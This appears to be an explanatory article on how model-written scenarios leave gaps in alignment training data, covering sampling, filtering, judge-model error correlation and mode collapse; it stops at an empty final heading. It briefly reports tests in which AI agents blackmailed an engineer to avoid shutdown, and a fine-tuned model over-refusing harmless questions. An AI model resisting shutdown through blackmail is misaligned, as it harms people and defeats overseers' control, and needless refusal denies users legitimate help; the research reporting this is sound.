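# Gaps in alignment training data that a model writes for itself

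## How a model comes to write its own alignment training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, acquire their abilities from enormous amounts of text. They then go through alignment training, which is intended to make them behave as their developer wants, for instance by answering honestly or refusing to help with a poisoning. Several developers describe the behaviour they want in a document of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution and some others call a model spec.

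A document of principles does not change a model by itself. The model has to apply the principles to thousands of described situations, called scenarios. For example, a nurse asks what to do about a colleague's drinking, or an AI agent sorting a company's email discovers an affair. At first people wrote the scenarios. Now models write a large share of them, and the writer is often an earlier version of the model in training. Text that a model writes for use in training is called synthetic data. It saves a lot of labour, but the risk is that if the writing model never produces a situation, the next model never practises applying its principles to it.

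### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining. The developer collects text from the web and elsewhere and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a doctor's or a villain's. Its pretraining prior is the behaviour it tends towards at this point, before anyone has taught it how to behave.

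A model writes one token at a time. It gives a probability for each possible next token, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Researchers call this sampling. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If researchers ask a model for a scenario a thousand times with the same prompt, they get a thousand samples from the same distribution. Texts with a high probability will appear many times, while texts with a very low probability may never appear.

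The next step is fine-tuning on examples, which uses the same algorithm as pretraining but on a much smaller set of conversations that show the wanted behaviour. The algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log p(token | tokens before it) over all the tokens in the examples. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to what the examples contain.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with model answers. The developer supplies only a prompt, meaning the text a model receives. The model samples several answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The scores often come from a preference model, a second model that has learned from many comparisons which of two answers a judge would favour. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, writes the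 aim as making the following as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, and r the score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that an earlier reference version gives to it, and β sets the penalty for drifting from that version. The average is over prompts drawn from P, which Song calls a task distribution. The survey sorts the research into three stages: producing the answers, judging them, and turning the judgements into a training signal. All three start once a prompt exists. The source of P gets far less attention, and Song lists alignment at the level of prompts among the open problems.

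### Constitutional AI

The practice of aligning a model with its own output goes back to *Constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic published at the end of 2022. Until then, developers had relied on crowdworkers to compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then asked the same model to criticise its answer, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked for a revision, it produced an answer that advised against the hacking. They ran four rounds of this per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 short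 principles at random to steer the criticism. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers.

In a second stage, the fine-tuned model gave two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picked the one that better fit a principle. A preference model trained on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness then supplied the scores for reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues describe the list of principles as the only human oversight in the process. That is fair as far as judgements of harm go. The prompts are another matter, and people had a larger part in them at the start than at the end:

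| Prompts | People wrote | A model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Provoking harm, first stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Asking for help, first stage | 135,296 | 0 |
| Provoking harm, added for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
| Asking for help, added for reinforcement learning | 0 | 474,300 |
| All prompts in reinforcement learning | 177,792 | 1,105,777 |

A model had written about 86% of the situations in the final stage, and about 94% of the provocations. For the first batch of machine-written provocations, the researchers showed a pretrained model a few examples and let it continue the series, a technique called few-shot prompting. The human provocations came from crowdworkers whose task was to bait a chatbot. So by 2022 the model was already adding new situations to respond to, as well as grading its own answers.

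### What developers do now

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for Claude and described how it uses the document. Claude itself uses the constitution to generate several kinds of synthetic data: material that helps a model learn what the constitution contains, conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. All of this data can be used to train future versions of Claude. The conversations matter most for the question of gaps, because whoever writes them decides in practice which situations count as relevant.

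Developers now use synthetic text at nearly every stage of training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines a step between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads documents about how it should behave. These documents are written in the style of ordinary web text, with no user or assistant in them. The researchers start from a short human-written specification of a fact, rule or motivation, have a model expand it into documents of many types for many audiences, and train on one million to one billion tokens of the result. At the upper end of that range, the corpus is too large for anyone to read through.

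People are still part of the process. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released with them in June 2026, mentions synthetic data from other models in the training mix, as well as crowdworkers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model to find weaknesses. Their attacks can introduce situations that no model has written down. This doesn't show how much of the total data they supply, and it is easier to see who does what in a single dataset.

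### One dataset, step by step

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, when they acted as agents in invented business settings, sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe what the company did about it. One remedy was a small dataset, about three million tokens, that they call "difficult advice". In each conversation a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight, and asks Claude what to do. The dilemma is the user's, and Claude only advises. (Training on these conversations sharply reduced the blackmail and similar conduct in tests, a result that needs a discussion of its own.)

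Kutasov and colleagues built the data in six steps.

1. Split the constitution. People supply the constitution and a one-line summary of their worry, which here was a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude reads both and lists principles that have a basis in the text and seem to bear on the worry. People therefore choose the problem, while Claude chooses which principles are relevant to it.

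2. Write scenarios. For each principle Claude lists types of prompt, and for each type it invents a scenario that should put the principle to the test. People fix the general form, a user who needs help with a hard problem at moderately high stakes. They leave the types "very open ended" on purpose, so that Claude can range widely. One scenario concerned a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. The trade, the setting and the temptation are all Claude's choice.

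3. Draft the prompt. Claude turns the scenario into a message from the user and a system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a business gives a model before any user arrives. The human decision at this point was which Claude to use. The team took Claude Sonnet 4, because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the very misconduct they wanted to remove.

4. Review the prompt. Claude gets the draft back with written guidance from people who had looked at earlier batches and disliked certain habits. Too many system prompts opened with "You are". Users introduced themselves by name, or wrote long, orderly messages with more background than a real person would bother to give. Claude also sees a trial answer, which helps to show whether the scenario was too far-fetched to take seriously. People define the faults, and Claude finds and repairs them.

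5. Answer. Claude responds to the improved prompt, with a passage from the constitution about safety added to its instructions. People decide on the addition, and Claude writes the advice.

6. Rewrite the answer. A fresh copy of Claude receives the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites the answer to fit that section more closely. The standard is a human text. Claude judges how well the answer meets it. When the researchers tried leaving steps out, the loss of this one did the most damage.

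In one example conversation, which the team picked at random, the user is a cybersecurity architect for a power grid in the Pacific Northwest. Since a 2019 accident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, staff there have had to approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers have begun to exploit the delay, and the user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20 or 25%. Claude declines to name a number. It asks whether anyone has fixed the causes of the 2019 accident, suggests letting easily reversible measures run at once while people approve the drastic ones, and says that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should make the decision. The conversation gives good practice in applying a principle about human oversight, in a setting that few people would have thought of.

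It also shows that no person writes a scenario at any step, or compares the collection with a list of situations it should include. The guidance in step 4 comes closest, since its stated purpose is to make the prompts more diverse, but it is about phrasing and plausibility and does not identify any kind of situation missing from earlier batches. Steps 4 to 6 can greatly improve an existing conversation, such as one about a power grid, but they cannot add conversations that steps 1 and 2 did not start.

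Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used the procedure with even less human involvement. They had a later model, Claude Opus 5, invent the scenarios, rewrite the drafts and score the finished documents, and they discarded documents that failed their filters. This produced about 18,000 documents, some 45 million tokens, from Claude's constitution. For comparison, they produced a second set of the same size from a model-written handbook on careful work that had no ethical content. They chose Opus 5 because Anthropic rated it as its best-aligned model at the time. That is a sensible reason to trust its answers but a weaker reason to trust the variety of its scenarios, since a model may respond well to every situation it is given and still be poor at thinking up situations.

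### Two claims

The worry about this way of working combines two claims of very different strength.

The first is that a model gets no practice with situations that are not generated. This is close to certain, because it follows from how training objectives are calculated. In fine-tuning, every term of the loss comes from a token in some example. In reinforcement learning, the average runs over prompts drawn from P, and a prompt with probability zero under P adds nothing to it. But practice can also come from other sources, such as a crowdworker's attack or a human-written prompt, so the claim holds only for situations that every source has missed. It is also hard to say when two situations are the same. The grid conversation may also be practice for one about a hospital that wants to automate its alarms. If so, fewer situations go unpractised than a list of missing topics would suggest.

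The second claim, that a model will go wrong in situations it has not practised, is still open. Kutasov and colleagues grant that nobody can list and train on every scenario in which Claude might misbehave. Anthropic's approach therefore depends on the second claim being false for most situations. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Claude's Constitution* when they explain that they prefer judgement to rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, whereas good judgement can adapt to a new one. On this view, a few thousand well-chosen dilemmas teach a way of thinking that the model also applies in situations its training never mentioned.

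But in the same document, Askell and colleagues say they believe that even narrow training tends to have broad effects. They imagine a model that has learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does the person no good. Such a model might come to see itself as the kind of entity that protects itself first, and act that way in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions. A bad lesson can therefore generalise as widely as a good one. In a situation the data left out, the model's behaviour will come from some mixture of its pretraining prior and what it learned from the situations it did practise. That mixture may work well for a question about copyright but fail for an agent working unsupervised with a company's email, and only experiments can show which gaps are harmless.

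## Three ways a situation goes missing from generated data

Suppose a developer asks a generator, the model that writes the scenarios, for n of them. Let q be the probability that any one scenario is of some particular type, for instance one in which an AI agent doing a charity's bookkeeping notices that the founder's son draws two salaries. (q adds up the probabilities of every text that would count as this scenario, however worded.) Let a be the probability that such a scenario, once written, gets through the developer's filters with a usable answer attached. The expected number of training examples of this type is

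n × q × a

A type of situation can be missing or nearly missing from generated data in three ways. It can lie outside the generator's support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability, so that q, the probability of generating it, is exactly zero. It can lie inside the support but have a q so small that n samples will probably miss it. Or the generator can write it and the filters can discard it. In each case the next model ends up with no example, but more sampling helps only if q and a, the probability that an example passes the filters, are both above zero.

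### Outside the support

Strictly speaking, very little text is outside a language model's support. At each step, the model turns scores into probabilities with a function that gives every token a positive value. An unrestricted model therefore gives some probability to every finite text that the generation rules permit. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of mathematical and other reasoning, makes this point.

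Sampling rules can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Developers often use them to cut off the tail of the distribution at each step, because a very unlikely token can derail a text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, checked whether five open models could have produced each token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles under such rules. With k = 10, the models could not have produced about 18% of the tokens. With k = 50 or p = 0.9, the figure was about 8%. Rules that set a minimum probability for each token excluded fewer, but even the best excluded 4 to 5%.

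An 8% exclusion rate doesn't mean that 8% of situations are unreachable, because a situation can be told in many ways. If the rule cuts "embezzled", "took money" may survive. A particular passage is easier to lose. If exclusions fell independently, the model could reproduce a given 50-token passage written by a person only about 1.5% of the time. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that token rates don't determine which passages a model can reach. A cap on length is probably a stricter limit for alignment data, since some situations an agent meets make sense only after a long history of earlier work.

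The developer's instructions can have nearly the same effect. In the "difficult advice" data that Kutasov and colleagues built, the user was always the one facing the dilemma. Claude could have ignored the instructions and written a scenario in which it faced the temptation itself, but the instructions made that very unlikely.

### Possible but never drawn

Suppose a type of scenario has a probability q = 1 in 1,000,000 of appearing in each sample. In 10,000 samples, its expected count is 0.01, and the chance that it never appears, which is (1 − q)ⁿ for n samples, is about 99%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, (1 − q)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/q samples, or 3 million. One example gives a model little practice, and an expected hundred examples would take 100 million samples.

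If the same type makes up 1 in 10,000 of a released model's conversations, it occurs 100,000 times in a billion conversations. A billion is realistic because *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day, compared with hundreds to thousands of queries in a typical evaluation set.

In this example, the generator produces the type a hundred times less often than users do. Separately, the dataset is tiny compared with the amount of use. The last column below removes the difference in frequency by assuming that the generator produces the type exactly as often as users do.

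| Samples | Expected count if q is 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of none | Chance of none if q is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 37% |
| 18,000 (the size of Lowet and Kurzeja's set) | 0.018 | 98% | 17% |
| 491,142 (the provocations a model wrote for reinforcement learning in *Constitutional AI*) | 0.49 | 61% | practically zero |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 5% | practically zero |

A generator that imitated users perfectly would still have a 37% chance of missing a type of situation that occurs once in 10,000 queries if it produced 10,000 samples. Jones and colleagues point out that a small test can likewise miss failures that appear over a large enough number of queries, even when the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones.

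A developer won't normally know q but can calculate an upper limit for it. Wu and colleagues show that if a type doesn't appear in n independent samples, its probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the bookkeeping scenario doesn't appear in 10,000 samples, its probability under the generator could still be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 3,300. Its absence also provides no evidence about how often users will bring it up.

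All of this assumes independent draws from one distribution, but real pipelines tend to produce scenarios in clusters. Suppose a generator names 100 types of scenario and then writes 100 scenarios for each, which again makes 10,000. If each named type has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being ours, the expected count is still 0.01. But the generator had only 100 chances to name our type, so the probability of seeing it at all drops from about 1% to about 0.01%. (If it does appear, it appears 100 times.) The procedure of Kutasov and colleagues lists types first and then writes scenarios, so the number of types it lists may matter more for coverage than the number of conversations it produces.

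### Written and then discarded

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) name and measure the third kind of loss in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted a model that would refuse to write targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election, as a civics tutor should. Their pipeline generated 40,293 manipulative requests. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered each request once, under an added instruction to refuse. A second model, WildGuard, then checked whether each answer was a refusal. The pipeline kept the request and answer as a training example if it was, and dropped both if it wasn't.

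The requests lost in this way form the drop set:

D = H \ f⁻¹(Ref)

H is the set of requests that the model should refuse, f is the process that generates and labels the data, and f⁻¹(Ref) is the set of requests for which f produced a verified refusal. D is the rest of H. It held 8,009 requests, or 19.88% of the total. The finished file contained 32,284 good examples, and nothing in it showed that a fifth of the requests were missing.

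Such a filter is more likely to remove the requests that the model often gets wrong. If the model attempts each request once, the chance that a request is kept equals the chance that the model answers it acceptably. From 1,000 requests that the model gets right 98% of the time and 1,000 that it gets right 10% of the time, the filter keeps about 980 easy requests and 100 hard ones, so the model gets nearly ten times as much practice on the easy requests.

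It is less certain whether this happened in the political data. López-Ávila and colleagues say only that the dropped requests may be the hardest, and they did not grade them for difficulty. In mathematics, where problems have been graded by difficulty, *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined MetaMathQA, a well-known training set built by sampling the same number of solutions for every problem and keeping those with the right final answer. The hardest of the five levels had more of the original problems than any other. After filtering, 51.1% of the problems in that level had no new solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the examples.

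Most of these losses are recoverable. López-Ávila and colleagues retried the failed requests, first with fresh samples and then with firmer instructions to refuse, which left 79 failures, or 0.20%. (Their logs don't record how many requests each round recovered, so the improvement may have come from the extra attempts or from the firmer wording.) Tong and colleagues found that models specialised in mathematics could reach a correct answer on more than 99% of 500 test problems, given enough attempts. In both cases, the gaps arose largely because too little effort went into each item.

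The size of a drop set also depends on what the filter checks for. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the recipe that López-Ávila and colleagues later adapted, and lost only 0.16% of its harmful prompts with the same Qwen3-8B. Its prompts covered harm in general, and its filter, Llama Guard 3, removed answers that it classified as unsafe, whereas WildGuard kept only answers that it classified as refusals. Llama Guard's elections category covers false information about electoral systems but not persuasion, so it could pass an answer that WildGuard would reject. A low drop rate can therefore mean that the model did well or that the filter missed its mistakes. Within the *ThinkSafe* experiments, which all used the same filter, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.84% and another small model lost 12.86%, which fits the idea that filtering removes the largest share of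 prompts from the models with the most to learn.

Filling the drop set was not enough to produce a well-behaved model. After training only on the nearly complete set of refusals, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75% of manipulative political requests, up from 9.47%, but it also refused 74% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, up from 2%. The data included almost every request the model should refuse but no similar requests that it should answer.

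Filtering the scenarios themselves can also create gaps. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude look for drafts too far-fetched to take seriously. This is reasonable, since a model may learn little from an obviously invented situation, but some real emergencies would also look far-fetched as training examples, and the filter could remove them.

### What a judge model can and cannot repair

A judge model scores or filters generated scenarios and answers. It can raise or lower a but does not affect q, because it receives only what the generator has produced. It could detect that a collection contains nothing about prisons only if someone gave it the whole collection and asked what is missing, which is a different task.

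Even on the material it receives, a judge may make the same mistakes as the generator. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that check true-or-false claims. If they accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim with probability

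p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same case 0.5% of the time. If the better model is wrong only when the other is too, both are wrong 5% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors gives about 2.9%, nearly six times the rate for independent errors.

That correlation is the average Gorbett and colleagues found between models of the same family when they read verdicts off the internal activity of 15 open models. Between families it was 0.26, which in the example would reduce the shared errors to 2.2%. The benefit in the real data was smaller. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A judge from another company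 therefore gives little protection against shared errors, and a more accurate judge may help more.

Several groups have found that models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Uniform guessing among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%, though that is a low bar, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their errors.
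- Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 once they controlled for how accurate the scored model was.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. With an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. People often disagree about these items as well, so some of the "errors" are minority readings.

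Another test is closer to how developers use judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models score essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. They then compared a specialised classifier's most confident errors with ordinary language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated the classifier's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their answers were independent of the classifier's. With a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

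Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three leading models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made mostly different errors when checking the work of AI agents. Their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. Some judges were strict and others lenient, and each made its own kinds of mistakes. An overlap this low can still be above chance, since two judges that err independently on a tenth of the items would share only about 5% of their combined errors. But the result suggests that on long, complicated tasks a second judge can catch many of the errors the first one misses.

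These experiments all compared verdicts on items that the researchers supplied, and none tested whether two models leave out the same situations. That shared errors imply shared omissions is an inference, but it is plausible when one model both writes and reviews the scenarios, as Claude does in the procedure of Kutasov and colleagues. If the model overlooks some situations where a principle applies while writing, it is likely to overlook them again while reviewing. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a problem in evaluation as well, in which a judge related to the generator can give inflated scores to a model trained on that generator's data.

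### Proposing a situation and handling it

However, q depends on the prompt. A request for "an ethical dilemma at work" might produce the charity's bookkeeping agent once in a million samples, while one that mentions the charity, the agent and the two salaries will produce it nearly every time. A model can therefore write a much wider range of situations when prompted than it does by default, and a low q doesn't prove that it can't write a particular one. But someone must already have the situation in mind to write a prompt that names it.

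A model that fails to propose a situation may still handle it well. The probability that it writes a scenario when asked for scenarios doesn't mathematically constrain the probability that it answers well when given that scenario. In use, the model doesn't have to come up with the bookkeeping case, because the case is already in its input.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a gap of this kind for facts. They asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. The models therefore held information that they practically never wrote out. This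 is only an analogy for scenarios, since the models were small and a fact is much simpler than a dilemma. Extracting the information also took a trained classifier, so a model would not necessarily have acted on it.

A model can also handle a situation badly even when examples of it are easy to generate. The pipeline of López-Ávila and colleagues easily produced tens of thousands of requests for political manipulation, but Qwen3-8B refused fewer than one in ten such requests before training.

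For the bookkeeping agent, the harm depends on how often a model fails in a situation it has never practised, which the sampling calculation does not include. The situation comes up 100,000 times in a billion conversations, so a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean 100 failures, and a rate of one half would mean 50,000.

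## Why one model keeps returning to the same situations

Whether a situation appears in generated data depends largely on q, the probability that the generator writes it. Training partly determines q. A pretrained model spreads its probability over a wide variety of text, but the training that turns it into a useful assistant tends to concentrate that probability on a few typical outputs. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode of a distribution, its most probable value. The term comes from work on an older kind of generative model, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) notes that writers on language models use it rather loosely. Its core meaning is that one model returns a few typical outputs where many would be valid.

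### Elias in the lighthouse

Stories are the clearest example. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four current models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five versions of the request "Write a story" and ran each version 1,000 times per model. About half of the 20,000 stories had a lighthouse, more than a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker". Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

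Simple imitation doesn't explain this. "Elias" is about 900 times more frequent in the generated stories than in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched the training data of OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute publishes, and found that the 11 words were rare in the pretraining text. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later stages of training contained any of the words. The share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

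*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) overstates Hamilton and Mimno's result by describing it as tracing the pattern to 3,053 stories. That count includes any story that mentions a baker or a mayor, and Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without those stories to see whether the lighthouses went away. They conclude that the frequency of the words in the training data cannot explain their dominance. They suspect, but have not tested, that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and towards safe material such as lighthouse keepers. OLMo 3 trained on about 75,900 stories without any of these words and still kept returning to them, so varied training data does not guarantee that a model's writing will be varied.

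### From a rater's taste to a model's habit

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that the repetition starts with the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like and believe text more when it is familiar and easy to read. When two answers are equally good, this tendency could lead a rater to prefer the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

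They looked for it in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a pretrained model gave it. The more probable answers tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. (Equal correctness isn't quite equal quality, however. Some answers may be more probable because they are clearer, and a rater has good reason to reward that.)

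A preference model that learns from such ratings also learns the bias. Zhang and colleagues write its score as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good answer y really is for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to y, and ε is noise. The weight α sets how much typicality adds to the score, and it would be zero if raters had no bias toward typical answers. The HelpSteer ratings gave an estimate for α of 0.57 with one pretrained model as the reference and 0.65 with another.

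Reinforcement learning then turns a mild preference into a strong habit. Its aim is a high score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the reference model. If training finds the best possible solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

When r contains the typicality term, the exponential produces a second factor of π_ref, raised to the power α/β. Together the two factors give

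π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means that the results add up to 1 only after dividing by their total. Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same and cancels out, which leaves π_ref to the power γ. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare answers rarer.

Suppose a developer asks for an ethical dilemma at work, and the pretrained model could write four equally good scenarios. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so the third column gives each scenario's probability squared, divided by the sum of the four squares. The fourth column shows a stronger effect.

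| Scenario | Pretrained model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague fakes expenses | 60% | 78.3% | 97.0% |
| A manager hides a safety defect | 30% | 19.6% | 3.0% |
| A clerk reads a patient's file | 9.9% | 2.1% | 0.01% |
| A charity pays the founder's son twice | 0.1% | 1 in 460,000 | 1 in 80 trillion |

Before sharpening, the charity scenario would have appeared about ten times in 10,000 samples. With γ = 2, its expected count is 0.02. The example treats each scenario as a single text, but a real type of scenario covers many possible texts. Because the formula sharpens each text separately, a type spread thinly over many wordings loses even more probability than one concentrated in a few.

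We can't infer how large γ is in practice from the measured α, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and β varies between training runs. The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum. It gives us a good reason to expect narrowing, but we can't use it to predict how much narrowing will occur.

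Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation either. Zhang and colleagues had Tulu 3, an open model, continue poems at successive stages of its training. The pretrained version scored 45.4% on their measure of diversity. Fine-tuning on examples brought this down to 20.8%, and training on preferences to 10.8%, so more than two thirds of the loss came before preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work suggesting that other models lose most of their variety at a different stage.

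Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model without any bias towards the familiar, because exp(r/β) magnifies every difference in score. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises about 148-fold. Slightly but consistently higher scores for dilemmas about expenses could therefore push most other dilemmas out of the data.

### Asking for several answers at once

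Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training, which they call verbalized sampling. They prompt the model for five answers instead of one, each with its probability, and tell it to sample them at random from the full distribution. In a variant, they request only answers with a probability below 0.10, to get less typical ones.

The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply, or mode, and that the mode depends on the prompt. Asked to "Tell me a joke about coffee", the model repeats one stock joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a range of jokes. Models asked directly for a US state kept naming ones such as California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked Claude Sonnet 4 for states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of web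 text.

This suggests that a model can describe a distribution of answers but fail to reproduce it when giving answers one at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) is named for this contrast. One prompt in its experiments tells a model that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the intended distribution.

Verbalized sampling raised the diversity score for poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. People who compared pairs of outputs, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), also noticed a difference:

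| Task | One at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

When the Tulu model had finished preference training but was not yet fully trained, the method kept about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity in poems, while direct requests kept a quarter. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones.

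It is less clear how much the probabilities contribute. For jokes, asking for a plain list of five had already produced most of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling no better than asking for all the answers in a list, and sometimes worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain list and 87.2% with probabilities, while a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. The safer lesson is to ask for many scenarios in one request, so that the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

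In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how the effect changes a model trained on the resulting data. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 competition maths problems by each method, and another model write the solutions. They then fine-tuned three small models on each set and tested them on three maths benchmarks. Average accuracy was 32.8% without the extra training. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered it to 30.6%, while training on problems requested as a plain list raised it to 34.3%. Verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%, or 37.5% when the model continued the list over several turns. Moral dilemmas are very different from maths problems, so these results may not apply to them.

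At best, verbalized sampling restores the variety of the pretrained model. This limits its use for alignment data, since most human text predates AI agents and is unlikely to contain many of the situations that agents now encounter. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also point out that the method has no memory of earlier requests, so it can return the same five answers a thousand times. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes the same problem in generating training data, where a model without access to its earlier batches returns to its most probable outputs.

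Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested several remedies for repeated character names, using 20 models and 44,782 stories. Banning the stock names moved the repetition to new names and more than halved the share of names that real people have. They got much better results by asking for several sets of names and keeping a running count of those already used, which reduced the probability that two randomly chosen characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. A program can count names easily, but to count ethical dilemmas it would first have to decide which ones are the same.

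Developers can also change the model itself. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the internal numbers that mattered more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise". In six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this reduced repetition on three creativity tests and made the ideas more original. But on a test that asked for new uses of everyday objects, people found the ideas less useful. For scenarios, the equivalent drawback might be more far-fetched situations.

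### Whether different models repeat the same things

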